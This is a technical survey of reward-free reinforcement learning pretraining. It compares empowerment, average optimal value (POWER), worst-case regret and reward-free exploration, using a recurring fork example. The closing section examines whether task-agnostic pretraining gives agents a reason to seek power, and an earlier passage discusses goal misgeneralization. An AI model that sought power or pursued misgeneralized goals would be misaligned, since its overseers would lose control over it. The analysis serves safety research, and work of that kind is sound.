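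Sparse-TD-JEPA improved on TD-JEPA in all 13 environments. Nakshbandi and colleagues attribute this to the fitted reward. With ordinary TD-JEPA features, the fitted reward for a goal in a maze stayed high across almost the whole room, so the agent had little to guide it once inside. With sparse features, the fitted reward peaked at the goal. The mixture of training codes can't explain the improvement, because the original TD-JEPA setup uses the same mixture. Some codes are drawn at random from all directions and others are the codes of recorded states, which in effect mixes dense rewards with single goals. The result also suggests that fairly specialized features may do no harm when an agent has 50 of them rather than one.

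Using learned features matters more than which method learned them, at least on well-covered data. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, compared their method, RLDP, with others on 16 DeepMind Control tasks. Averaged over the tasks, features from an untrained network scored 170, forward-backward representations 576, a related method called proto successor measures 580, and RLDP 586. The methods differed more clearly on narrow data, where RLDP beat all its rivals on five of six tasks. Jajoo and colleagues argue that the other methods do worse there because they evaluate actions that don't appear in the data.

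Longer codes don't necessarily reduce the total error. Di Ventura and colleagues calculated every source of error exactly in a grid world with 104 states. As the number of features grew, successor features could describe rewards more accurately, but policies for so many different codes became harder to learn, and the total error stayed about the same. They also distinguish the distribution of rewards used in training from the one used in testing. An agent that learns to generalize across codes does worse on rewards far from those it trained on, so its return on them can fall well short of the average optimal value even when its training loss is close to the limit.

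## Mutual-information skills and empowerment

VISR, which nearly maximizes average performance over white-noise tasks, began as a way to maximize mutual information. Many other pretraining methods also maximize mutual information, and most of them use no reward distribution. In simple deterministic environments, they still favor the states with higher average optimal value, but they may not when actions have uncertain results or some rewards vary together.

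### Having options and using them

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. An outcome with N equally likely values has an entropy of log₂ N bits, or ln N nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The mutual information between two quantities is the average amount by which learning one reduces the entropy of the other.

In skill learning, a skill is a policy with a label. The agent draws a label Z at random, follows the matching policy for a while and ends up in some state S. The skill mutual information is

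I(Z; S) = entropy of S − average entropy of S once Z is known.

The mutual information between skills and the states they reach is high when the skills together reach many different states but each skill is predictable. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) uses it to measure how many distinct skills an agent has, counting two skills that lead to the same state as one.

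The table shows some skill sets for an agent at the head of the triple branch. The last column assumes that rewards are independent and uniform, and that the agent sees its reward before it picks a skill.

| Where the skills lead | Skill mutual information, skills equally likely | Average reward per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always b | 0 bits | 1/2 |
| A random end state, whatever the label | 0 bits | 1/2 |
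| b or c | 1 bit | 2/3 |
| b, c or d | 1.58 bits | 3/4 |

Empowerment is the highest mutual information that any set of skills could achieve from a state. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, using sequences of n actions instead of skills and looking at the state n steps later. Empowerment is 1.58 bits at the head of the triple branch, even if the agent hasn't yet learned any route, and 0 at the head of the single branch.

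In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani present empowerment as a measure of preparedness. They point out that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open and haven't worked out how a corkscrew would affect the rest of their lives. Empowerment is meant to capture this preference without a list of future tasks.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can't literally maximize empowerment, because empowerment is a property of a state. A policy can only get closer to the maximum in its current state or visit states where the maximum is high. Ji and colleagues call the maximum "potential empowerment" and the information that actual skills carry "effective empowerment". They illustrate the difference with a mountain that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent rewarded for potential empowerment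 climbs to the summit and stays there, because every trail starts there. An agent that maximizes effective empowerment from the summit learns to go down a different trail with each skill.

In the fork, the first agent would take the triple branch and, if it could, wait at its head. The second would start at that head and learn the routes to b, c and d. Each practice run would finish in an end state with no empowerment. This is the earlier distinction between choosing where to be and improving what one can do from there, but both kinds of training are called empowerment. For example, in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) pretrain a policy on empowerment and expect it to start closer to the best policy for a later task than a random policy would.

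Skill learning can fall slightly short of a state's empowerment even when every skill is as good as possible. Ji and colleagues give an example with two skills and two end states, where the agent can reach the first end state with a probability of at most 1/2. If the agent uses both skills equally often, the mutual information between skill and end state is 0.311 bits. To reach the maximum of 0.322 bits, it must use the less predictable skill only 40% of the time. Some well-known methods fix equal probabilities for a finite list of skills, so they can't reach the maximum in cases like this. Drawing skill labels from a continuous range avoids the problem, because a policy can assign a larger part of the range to one behavior.

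### Choosing freely among N end states

Suppose an agent can go directly to any of N end states, and its action fully determines which one it reaches. The mutual information between action and end state is then the entropy of the end state. That entropy is highest when all N are equally likely, so empowerment is log N. With independent, identically distributed rewards, POWER is the expected maximum of N draws.

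| End states | Empowerment, bits | POWER with uniform rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4/5 |
| 16 | 4 | 16/17 |

Both columns rise with N, as they would for any shared reward distribution that isn't constant, so in this setting empowerment and average optimal value rank states the same way. When the agent has no choices, however, empowerment is zero, while average optimal value equals the mean reward. Empowerment is a closer counterpart to the value of learning the reward, which is also zero in that case.

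The columns grow at different rates, however, and this affects which gambles an agent should take. Suppose an agent can take either a guaranteed choice between two end states or a coin toss that leaves it with either one end state or a choice of four. The average empowerment is 1 bit for both options, but the average POWER is 2/3 for the guaranteed pair and 0.65 for the coin toss, so an agent preparing for uniform rewards should take the pair.

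Empowerment and POWER agree even about gambles if rewards follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve used to model extreme events such as floods. The expected best of N rewards is then the mean reward plus ln N, so the value of learning the reward is exactly the empowerment in nats. Gumbel rewards have no upper limit, so they fall just outside the formal definition of POWER, but the averages exist. The agreement is weak because empowerment gives no reason to expect that future rewards will follow a Gumbel distribution. It also no longer holds when actions sometimes fail.

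### Horizons and intermediate states

Turner and colleagues give two kinds of counterexample in an appendix to their paper on power. The first concerns the horizon n, the number of steps after which empowerment looks at the agent's state. Suppose an agent at a hub has to step into one of two rooms, then back to the hub, and so on forever. After an odd number of steps it could be in either room, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number it is at the hub, so its empowerment is 0. Empowerment therefore keeps alternating between 0 and 1 bit as n grows, whereas POWER converges as the agent becomes more patient. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, POWER approaches 7/12, because the agent spends half its time in the better room and half at the hub.

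A fixed horizon also handles delay crudely. In the earlier comparison between an immediate choice of two end states and a delayed choice of three, a one-step horizon gives the immediate choice 1 bit of empowerment and the delayed choice none. With a two-step horizon, the immediate choice still has 1 bit and the delayed choice has 1.58. The agent's discount factor γ doesn't affect either ranking, whereas the ranking by POWER depended on whether γ was above 2/3.

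Ji and colleagues avoid a fixed horizon by using the agent's state at a random time, which has probability 1 − γ of arriving at each step. The hub's empowerment then approaches half a bit as γ approaches 1. The immediate choice has γ × 1 bit and the delayed choice has γ² × 1.58 bits, so the delayed choice has more empowerment once γ exceeds 0.63. That is close to POWER's threshold, but the two measures rank these choices differently when γ is between 0.63 and 0.67.

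The other counterexample still holds after this repair. In a simple version, an agent passes through one of two middle states and then settles in one of two end states. In the first environment, each middle state leads to its own end state, while in the second, the agent can go from either middle state to either end state. The agent can reach two states at every horizon, so empowerment is 1 bit in both environments, and a random horizon doesn't distinguish them either. But the agent can choose the better middle state and the better end state independently only in the second environment. With uniform rewards and γ = 1/2, its POWER is 0.617 in the first environment and 0.667 in the second.

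Turner and colleagues suggest that one could adjust empowerment to measure information about the agent's whole path. This adjusted empowerment would be 1 bit in the first environment, which has two possible paths, and 2 bits in the second, which has four. They still consider POWER better suited to Markov decision processes, because its definition uses optimal value directly.

### How information guarantees some reward

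Empowerment could still be useful if a high value guaranteed a certain level of average optimal value. Salge and colleagues had conjectured that it is a task-independent motivation that helps with a wide range of goals. Ji and colleagues proved a version of this for environments with finitely many states. (Their theorem concerns the average reward, while an older one about learned skills concerns the worst possible reward.)

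The agent has a set of skills, each with its own occupancy. It sees a white-noise reward function R, whose variance at each state s is 1/b(s), where b(s) is that state's share of the reference distribution. The agent then follows the skill with the highest expected return. The average of this best return is

Gaussian width = the mean, over R, of the highest return of any skill.

The name comes from geometry, where the width of a set describes how far it extends in a random direction. Here the set consists of occupancies and the direction is the reward function.

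Gaussian width is closely related to the quantities already defined. If the skills include an optimal policy for every reward function, the width is the average optimal value for white-noise rewards, per unit of discounted time. If they don't, it is what an agent restricted to those skills would earn. The proof that mutual information sets a lower bound on it has four steps:

1. Pick any skill, and compare it with a blind policy that chooses among the skills at random. The best skill for R earns at least as much as the better of these two.
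2. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. Both returns average zero over R, because every state's mean reward is 0. So the width is at least half the average size of the gap.
3. The gap has a normal distribution. Its standard deviation is the distance between the skill's occupancy and the blind policy's occupancy, where the squared difference at each state is divided by b(s). The average size of a normal variable with mean 0 is about 0.80 standard deviations, so the width is at least 0.40 times this distance. This is true for every skill, and therefore also for the root-mean-square distance over all the skills.
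4. Mutual information also measures how far the skills' occupancies are from the blind policy's. Standard inequalities show that it is at most c times the same root-mean-square distance, with c about 0.80.

Together these steps give

Gaussian width ≥ I(Z; S) / (c√(2π)) ≈ 0.5 × I(Z; S), in nats.

This holds for every set of skills, including the one that achieves the state's empowerment. So under white noise, the average optimal value of a state is at least about half its empowerment. In the fork, if each end state has a share of 1/4, the theorem gives a lower bound of 0.54 at the head of the triple branch, where the true value is about 1.69. At the head of the single branch, the bound and the true value are both 0.

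These values suggest that the guarantee is often loose. Ji and colleagues found that it loosens as the number of end states increases. With two end states that the agent can reach with certainty, the width is 2.3 times the guaranteed value, and with sixteen it is 5.1 times. The guarantee is also loose when the agent has little control. In their tests with four end states, it tightened as the agent's actions became more reliable.

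In a geometric counterpart to the theorem, Ji and colleagues prove that a state's empowerment is the radius of its set of reachable occupancies, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence describes how much one probability distribution differs from another. At the head of the triple branch, the center of the set is an equal mixture of b, c and d, and each of the three end states lies ln 3 nats from it. An agent that picks a skill at random on each attempt needs three attempts on average to reach b, while one that commits to the right skill needs one. Empowerment is also the average logarithm of this speed-up, here ln 3.

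This helps explain why empowerment is high in doorways, where the choice of skill strongly affects how soon the agent reaches states on either side.

### A lower bound is not a ranking

A state with more empowerment has a higher guaranteed value than a state with less, but its actual value may be lower. For example, suppose an environment has five end states, each with an independent normal reward of mean 0 and variance 1. One branch lets the agent choose between two of them and reach its choice with certainty. The other lets it aim for any of the remaining three, but it reaches its target with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1.

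| | Two certain ends | Three uncertain ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empowerment, nats | 0.693 | 0.460 |
| Width guaranteed by the theorem | 0.154 | 0.102 |
| Actual Gaussian width | 0.564 | 0.592 |

(The guaranteed values are smaller than before because white noise would give each of five equal states a variance of 5, not 1.)

The best of two such rewards averages 0.564 and the best of three averages 0.846. On the uncertain branch, the agent gets the best reward with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Its expected reward is therefore 0.7 times the best reward plus 0.1 times the sum of all three. The sum averages zero, which leaves 0.7 × 0.846 = 0.592.

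So an agent that prepares for an unknown reward should take the uncertain branch, and one that maximizes empowerment should take the other, because unreliable actions reduce information much faster than they reduce reward. Compared with perfect aim, missing the target a fifth of the time reduces the width by 30% and the information by 58%. If control is very weak, doubling it roughly doubles the width and quadruples the information.

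The same result holds for any independent rewards with the same symmetric distribution, not only normal ones. On average, the best of three such rewards exceeds the mean by exactly 1.5 times as much as the best of two. Since 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, the uncertain branch's advantage over the mean is 5% larger than the certain branch's. With uniform rewards, POWER is 0.675 on the uncertain branch and 0.667 on the certain one. If exactly one of the five end states is the goal, each equally likely, the agent reaches it with probability 0.48 on the uncertain branch and 0.40 on the certain one. With any of these symmetric distributions, the two measures disagree when the chance of hitting the target is between about 0.78 and 0.90.

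Ji and colleagues make the same point with a different pair of environments. In the first, the agent can reach either of two end states with certainty. In the second, it has three end states and reaches its target with probability 23/30 and each of the others with probability 7/60. They report more information in the first environment and a larger width in the second. But they set the reference shares separately for each environment, so each reward has variance 2 in the first and 3 in the second, which gives widths of about 0.80 and 0.95. With variance 1 in both, the widths would be 0.564 and 0.550, and the first environment would have both more information and the larger width. Their conclusion is correct, but their example depends on the second environment having more variable rewards. The example in the table above avoids this dependence because its agent reaches its target slightly more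 often.

A similar bound exists for single goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, study one-step environments in which any of N outcomes might be the goal. In the simplest case of their inequality, if every outcome is equally likely to be the goal, then

average optimal value ≥ 2^(empowerment in bits) / N.

This guarantees values of 0.40 and 0.32 for the two branches. The actual values are 0.40 and 0.48, so the guarantee again ranks the branches in the wrong order.

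It is unclear how often such reversals happen outside constructed examples. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, eight actions led to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. One of their scores ranks states by how likely the agent is to reach a randomly chosen goal, which is average optimal value for single goals. Its rank correlation with empowerment (Kendall's τ) was 0.58, so the two ordered about 79% of pairs of states the same way. Agreement may be lower in environments where the agent has useless options, since every outcome here was a possible goal.

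### Smooth rewards and unequal variances

The guarantee from white noise requires every state to have its own independent reward. This is usually unrealistic in a continuous space, because places that are close together tend to be about equally good. Ji and colleagues consider rewards that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. They put K end states inside a ball of radius ε and let the agent choose freely among them. Its skill mutual information is γ log K, which grows without limit as K increases, but no two skills can differ in return by more than 2γε.

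For example, a robot that can stop at any of 1,000 distinguishable positions within half a centimeter of a point has almost 10 bits of empowerment if γ is close to 1. If rewards change by at most 1 per meter, its best and worst choices differ in reward by at most 0.01. A robot that can only choose between two rooms ten meters apart has about 1 bit, but its choices could differ in reward by up to 10. A more precise sensor would increase the first robot's empowerment without preparing it for any additional task.

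Discrete environments have the same problem when rewards are correlated. Suppose the rewards of b, c and d are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair has correlation ρ. The Gaussian width at the head of the triple branch is then 0.846 × √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75 it is half as large as with independent rewards, and with ρ = 1 it is zero because the three end states always have the same reward. Empowerment is 1.10 nats for every value of ρ.

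Ji and colleagues' general result covers any normal reward distribution with mean 0. They consider patterns of reward across the states, such as high at b and low at c, and find the one that varies least. The guaranteed width is the one for white noise multiplied by the square root of that pattern's variance. For b, c and d, this factor is √(1 − ρ). If some pattern doesn't vary at all, the guaranteed width is zero. They also show that for any number of skills, there is a reward distribution with a fixed total variance under which the skills carry γ log K of information but have a width of zero, because all the variation in reward is in patterns that affect every skill equally.

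These results all assume that every state has the same mean reward. Adding 0.3 to a's reward gave the single branch more POWER than the triple branch, but the single branch's empowerment was still zero. Empowerment can't reflect differences in mean reward because its definition doesn't include a reward distribution.

Empowerment has one advantage over POWER with independent rewards. If an agent can't control a lamp, listing "lamp on" and "lamp off" as separate states doesn't change the agent's empowerment.

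### Empowering someone else

The first formal link between empowerment and reward came from research on assistance. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, consider a robot that tries to increase a person's influence on the future without working out what she wants. They measure her effective empowerment, the information her actions carry about later states, added up over time with discounting. Their theorem states that

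√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × the person's average reward,

where e is about 2.72 and β describes how consistently she chooses actions with higher value. It rests on these assumptions:

- The person's actions follow a standard model of imperfect choice, in which better actions are more likely but not certain.
- Her reward function is drawn evenly from all ways of dividing a fixed total among the states, shifted so that the mean is zero.
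- The two together can reach every state.
- The discount rate γ is sufficiently close to 1.

The proof uses what her actions reveal about her reward. When γ is close to 1, the relevant future is so distant that we can learn about it from her present action only by learning what she wants. Her actions can therefore carry no more information about that future than about her reward. They reveal little about her reward unless some actions are worth much more to her than others, which requires her to be able to earn a high reward.

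The theorem doesn't cover the fork, because it assumes that the distant future doesn't depend on the present state, and the fork's end states are permanent. For a given level of empowerment, the person's guaranteed reward is also proportional to 1/β, so the guarantee weakens as she gets better at choosing and approaches zero for a perfect chooser. Ji and colleagues' theorem has no such factor and assumes that the agent always picks its best skill. Both theorems give a lower bound and no ranking. Myers and colleagues warn that empowerment can conflict with what a person wants. Having a child leaves a family with fewer choices of vacation, but a robot shouldn't try to stop them from having one.

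Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how far the two can diverge when a person can do many things that don't matter to her. She has four possible goals, and the robot decides which of two interfaces works. One lets her move to any of the goals, while the other blocks all four but lets her flip any one of seven unrelated switches at each step. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure information about the whole path, as in the fix that Turner and colleagues suggested.

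| Interface | Possible paths in three steps | Empowerment | Chance of reaching her goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven switches | 512 | 9 bits | 0 |
| Four goals | 13 | 3.7 bits | 1 |

A robot that maximized her empowerment would give her the switches. With more switches or more time, their lead in empowerment over the other interface would grow without limit. But the average optimal value over the four goals is 0 for the switches and 1 for the other interface.

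Skill mutual information can also miss a simpler failure. In another of their examples, a person has two equally likely goals and an interface that delivers the one she pursues 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both. The outcome carries 0.9 bits of information about her goal. If someone swaps the two successful outcomes, it still carries 0.9 bits, but she never gets what she wants. An agent that learns its own skills can handle a swap by recording where each skill leads and choosing accordingly. Gaussian width assumes that the agent has done this, while mutual information would be just as high if the agent had no idea which skill to use.

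## Guarantees for the worst possible reward

A designer who trusts no reward distribution can look for a guarantee that holds for every reward function in a set, such as all those with rewards between 0 and 1, without assigning them probabilities. Preparing for the worst reward in the set usually differs from preparing for the average one, and the two lead to different choices in the fork.

### Worst-case value and two kinds of regret

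The worst-case value of a state is its optimal value under whichever reward function makes that value lowest. If rewards can be anything between 0 and 1, the worst reward function is zero everywhere. Every state in every environment then has a worst-case value of 0, so the two branches of the fork have the same worst-case value.

A branch with more options can have a higher worst-case value if the set of rewards is more limited. Zahavy and his co-authors let rewards be negative but require their squares to add up to at most 1, so making one end state worse leaves less room to make the others bad. On the single branch, the worst reward is −1 at a. On the triple branch, it is higher, about −0.58 (−1/√3) at each of b, c and d. However, an agent that picked b, c or d at random without seeing the reward would have the same guarantee. The triple branch is better here because the agent can choose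 at random among three end states, and learning the reward doesn't improve the guarantee.

In *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021) built a set of policies one at a time. In each round, they found the reward for which the best policy in the set did worst, and trained a new policy for that reward. They also measured average return over 500 random rewards in a grid world where the agent collects items. Four of their policies reached an average that two simpler methods needed seven and nine policies to match. So preparing for the worst reward also helped on average, though the test rewards were drawn evenly from all directions, which probably suited a varied set of policies.

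In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) argue that maximizing worst-case value leads to overly conservative policies, and minimize the largest possible regret instead. Under this criterion, a reward function that is zero everywhere doesn't matter, because no other policy would have earned more.

Regret from the current state compares the agent's return with the best return it could still get. Regret from the original start also counts options the agent has already given up. The table shows the lowest worst-case regret an agent can achieve on each branch, per step spent in an end state, with rewards between 0 and 1.

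| Objective | Single branch | Triple branch | Better branch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average optimal value, uniform rewards | 1/2 | 3/4 | Triple |
| Worst-case value | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Regret from the branch head, reward revealed there | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Regret from the branch head, reward never revealed | 0 | 2/3 | Single |
| Regret from the start, reward revealed at the branch head | 1 | 1 | Tie |

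An agent on the single branch has no regret from its current state, since it has no other choice. On the triple branch, an agent that never learns its reward does best by picking an end state at random. If only one of the three gives a reward of 1, the agent misses that state two thirds of the time. An agent could therefore minimize this kind of regret by getting rid of its options.

The two kinds of regret can also lead an agent to change its plan without learning anything new. Suppose there are only two possible reward functions, and the agent won't learn which is true. Both give a reward of 0.6 at state c and 0 at d. One gives 1 at a and 0 at b, and the other reverses these. At the start, the agent minimizes its worst-case regret by taking the triple branch and going to c, which is 0.4 below the best reward in either case. Once the agent is on the triple branch, it can no longer reach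 a. If it now measures regret from its current state, c could still fall 0.4 short of b, but b could fall only 0.6 short of c, instead of 1 short of a. The agent now does best to go to b with probability 0.4 and to c otherwise.

*Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) proves that such reversals can't happen if the agent keeps counting the options it has given up and learns nothing along the way. If it learns something, its beliefs must also meet a further condition. An agent that maximizes an average over a fixed distribution never has this problem.

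### A coin toss at the fork

Suppose the agent learns its reward function only after it has chosen a branch, and wants to minimize its worst-case regret from the start. Let p be the probability that it takes the triple branch, and m the highest reward among b, c and d.

1. If a pays more than m, the agent regrets taking the triple branch. Its expected regret is p × (a − m), which is at most p.
2. If m is higher, the agent regrets taking the single branch. Its expected regret is (1 − p) × (m − a), which is at most 1 − p.
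3. The worst-case regret is the larger of p and 1 − p. It is smallest at p = 1/2, where it is 1/2.

So the agent should toss a coin to choose a branch. The branch heads' own rewards don't change this, because they can favor either branch equally. The number of end states on the triple branch doesn't matter either. Even if there were a thousand, the worst case for an agent on the single branch would still be one good end state on the other.

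With uniform rewards, the agent should always take the triple branch and earn 3/4 on average. Tossing a coin earns 5/8, so the worst-case guarantee lowers the average reward by 1/8 of a point per step.

The coin toss helps only if the worst reward can't depend on how the coin lands. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) makes this assumption and notes that the statistician Leonard Savage, who first proposed minimizing the largest regret, did too. If the reward can depend on the result of the toss, randomizing doesn't help, and each branch has a worst-case regret of 1.

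If the agent never learns its reward, the number of end states does matter. The worst reward function then gives reward only at the end state the agent is least likely to visit, so the agent should visit each of the four with probability 1/4, which means taking the triple branch three quarters of the time. By contrast, under uniform rewards, the triple branch is better on average only if the agent will learn its reward.

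Measured from the start, the triple branch clearly has lower worst-case regret if it offers everything the single branch does. If the triple branch led to a, c and d, an agent that learned its reward there could never regret taking that branch. This agrees with Tarsney's simplest definition of power, which ranks one position above another only if the first offers all the possibilities of the second and more.

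The answer also changes if the designer can rule out some rewards. Suppose the best reward on the single branch can exceed the best on the triple branch by at most L, and fall short of it by at most U. The agent should then take the triple branch with probability U/(L + U), and its worst-case regret is LU/(L + U). Regan and Boutilier narrow the set of rewards by asking people whether a reward is at least some number. Suppose the agent asks whether the reward for a is at least 1/2. If the answer is no, L = 1/2 and U = 1, so the agent takes the triple branch with probability 2/3. If the answer is yes, the probability is 1/3. Either answer reduces the worst-case regret from 1/2 to 1/3.

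### The least favorable distribution

We can treat worst-case regret as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an opponent picks the reward. The opponent may randomize by choosing a reward distribution D. For any fixed D, minimizing average regret from the start is the same as maximizing average return, because the agent's actions don't change the best return attainable from the start. If the agent learns the reward only after choosing a branch, it should therefore choose the branch with the highest average optimal value under D.

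John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that an agent in this game that chooses its policy before knowing D can guarantee the same expected regret as one that chooses after seeing D. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) describes the version in which the environment goes first and picks the worst prior, called the least favorable distribution.

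In the fork, a least favorable distribution gives a reward of 1 either only at a or only at b, each with probability 1/2. Each branch then has an expected reward of 1/2. The best end state always gives 1, so every policy has an expected regret of 1/2, and the opponent can guarantee at least that much regret. The coin toss guarantees the agent an expected regret of at most 1/2, so neither side can do better.

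The coin toss is therefore optimal on average for this distribution, but so is every other way of choosing a branch. The agent needs the coin only to protect itself against other distributions. In general, the actions that a worst-case solution mixes are equally good on average under the least favorable distribution. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a similar result for bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of success. Regret was highest when the prior was symmetric across the options, and the paper conjectures that the options are as hard as possible to tell apart under the worst prior.

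This gives minimax regret a reward distribution that comes from the method itself, but the distribution depends on the environment. If we add a third branch with one new end state, the new least favorable distribution puts the only reward on each branch a third of the time, and the agent takes each branch with probability 1/3. Minimizing worst-case regret from the start is therefore not the same as maximizing average optimal value for a distribution fixed in advance. (Nor is maximizing worst-case value, since the earlier example with menus showed that no single distribution need explain its whole ranking.)

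If an agent's regret is at most ε for every reward, its average regret is at most ε for every distribution over rewards, so a worst-case guarantee can still bound average regret tightly when ε is small. In the fork, ε can't be less than 1/2, because the agent has to choose a branch before it learns the reward. An agent that sees its task before acting can in principle bring ε down to zero.

The reverse doesn't hold, since an agent with low average regret can still fail badly on rare tasks. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study this for different maze layouts rather than different rewards. In their example, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. They prove that if other layouts are rare enough in training, a mouse that always runs to the corner can be nearly optimal on average. A policy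 with nearly the lowest possible worst-case regret can't do this, because its regret would be high in layouts where the cheese is elsewhere. In their experiments, training methods based on regret were more robust than training on random layouts, although they still sometimes produced agents that pursued the wrong goal.

### Learned skills and the cost of adapting

The best-known worst-case result about pretraining without rewards concerns skills that maximize mutual information with the states they reach. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that starts with some occupancy ρ, then sees a reward and adapts. Its total cost for a reward function is

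regret after adapting + KL(adapted occupancy ‖ ρ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a larger change in behavior costs more. The agent adapts in whichever way makes this total smallest. Their Theorem 4.1 states that the lowest possible worst-case cost, over all initial occupancies ρ, equals the highest mutual information that any set of skills can achieve. The best ρ is the average occupancy of those skills.

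A short proof goes as follows:

1. Whatever the reward, the agent can switch entirely to the best occupancy for it. It then has no regret, and its cost is that occupancy's divergence from ρ. So its cost is never more than the divergence of the furthest reachable occupancy.
2. The opponent can force this cost. Let q be the furthest occupancy, and let the reward in each state be log(q/ρ), or hugely negative where q is zero. Adapting to any occupancy other than q then costs the agent at least as much as adapting to q.
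3. The best ρ is therefore the one whose furthest reachable occupancy is as near as possible. That smallest distance is the radius which, as Ji and colleagues showed, equals the state's empowerment.

For a very patient agent at the head of the triple branch, the best initial policy goes to b, c and d equally often, and its worst-case cost is ln 3, about 1.10 nats. From the start of the fork, the best initial policy goes to each of the four end states equally often, and its worst-case cost is ln 4. This policy takes the triple branch with probability 3/4, as does the agent that never learns its reward.

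The theorem is about choosing an initial policy from a given state, and its cost shouldn't be used to choose the state itself. Minimizing the cost would send the agent to the head of the single branch, where the cost is zero. A state with more empowerment has a higher worst-case cost because the agent may have to change its behavior more.

The theorem also doesn't imply that this initial policy is best on average. Suppose b is the goal 90% of the time and c and d 5% each, and the reward is so large that the agent always adapts fully. Adapting from an initial policy that visits b, c and d with the same probabilities takes 0.39 nats on average, while adapting from the even one takes 1.10 nats for every goal. But adapting from the uneven policy takes 3.00 nats when the goal is c or d. The even policy is best on average if the three goals are equally likely, which is the least favorable distribution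 here.

The size of the rewards also matters, because the cost is the sum of regret and nats, weighted equally, and the theorem allows rewards of any size. With rewards between 0 and 1, the worst-case cost of the even policy at the head of the triple branch is only 0.55. If b gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing, the agent raises its share of time at b from 33% to 58%, because raising it further would add more in nats than it would remove in regret.

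Eysenbach and colleagues point out that this kind of learning is idealized, because the agent adjusts its occupancy directly, whereas a real agent must first learn how changes to its policy affect which states it visits. They also show that the skills alone don't prepare an agent for every reward. Each skill is optimal for some reward function, but under a mild condition there are at most as many distinct skills as states. With 10 states and two actions, there are at most 10 skills, while up to 1,024 policies might each be the only optimal one for some reward. An agent that only picks its best skill may therefore have high regret.

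### Near-optimal policies for every reward

Reward-free exploration gives a guarantee for every reward at once, without a cost for changing behavior. In the version by Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities. It explores for a number of episodes, each H steps long, and then has to find a good policy for any reward function without collecting more data. Their algorithm has four steps:

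1. For each state and each step of an episode, learn policies that try to be in that state at that step.
2. Pick among all these policies at random and record what happens.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities from the records.
4. Once a reward arrives, plan as if those estimates were correct.

With high probability, the resulting policies are all within ε of optimal, even if an opponent chooses the rewards after seeing the data. Here return is the undiscounted sum of H rewards between 0 and 1, and the error is an average over the episode's start states. For every reward function R,

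the mean, over start states s₀, of [V*_R(s₀) − the agent's return from s₀] ≤ ε.

Averaging both sides over D shows that the agent's average return is within ε of the average optimal value of the start states. This holds for every D at once, so there is no need to choose one. The guarantee is equally strong whether episodes begin at the head of the single branch or the triple branch, so it gives no reason to prefer either start state.

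The guarantee also doesn't cover states that the agent can hardly ever reach from the start. With S states, the algorithm can ignore any state that no policy reaches at a given step with probability above ε/(2SH²). The agent can lose at most H in reward when it reaches an ignored state, and there are at most S × H combinations of state and step, so ignoring these states lowers the expected reward by at most ε/2. If the path to the triple branch worked only once in a million attempts, the agent might never learn the routes to b, c and d. It could still meet the guarantee, although it would do badly if someone placed it at the head of that branch.

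Covering every reward takes more data than preparing for one. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, prove that an agent with A actions needs on the order of

H³ × S² × A / ε²

episodes when the transition probabilities may differ from step to step. Earlier algorithms already achieve this, apart from logarithmic factors. If the reward comes from a fairly small list fixed in advance, S replaces S² for small ε, so with 1,000 states the agent needs roughly a thousandth as many episodes.

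Exploration needn't divide its time equally between the branches. An agent that aimed for each of the four end states equally often would take the triple branch three times out of four, because it leads to three of them. But each episode starts afresh, so ending an exploration episode on that branch doesn't put the agent in a better position when the reward arrives.

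## Whether pretraining without a task gives an agent a reason to seek power

Reward-free exploration makes an agent more capable without putting it anywhere better. The worry that task-agnostic pretraining makes agents seek power runs together three claims:

- Pretraining raises what an agent can achieve from the state it is already in.
- Pretraining rewards an agent for moving to states with more power.
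- An agent that has learned to move to such states goes on doing so once it has a task.

### More power from the same state

Turner and colleagues measure an imperfect agent's power by what it would actually earn under each reward function, given the policies it knows. In their example, an agent can start by going left, which leads to a choice between two end states, or right, which leads to a choice among three. But reaching two of those three requires picking one exact action out of 10 to the power of 10 billion, which trial and error will practically never find.

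The table shows the power of a very patient agent at three stages of learning, with independent uniform rewards.

| What the agent knows | Power at the start | Power after going left | Power after going right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two hidden actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
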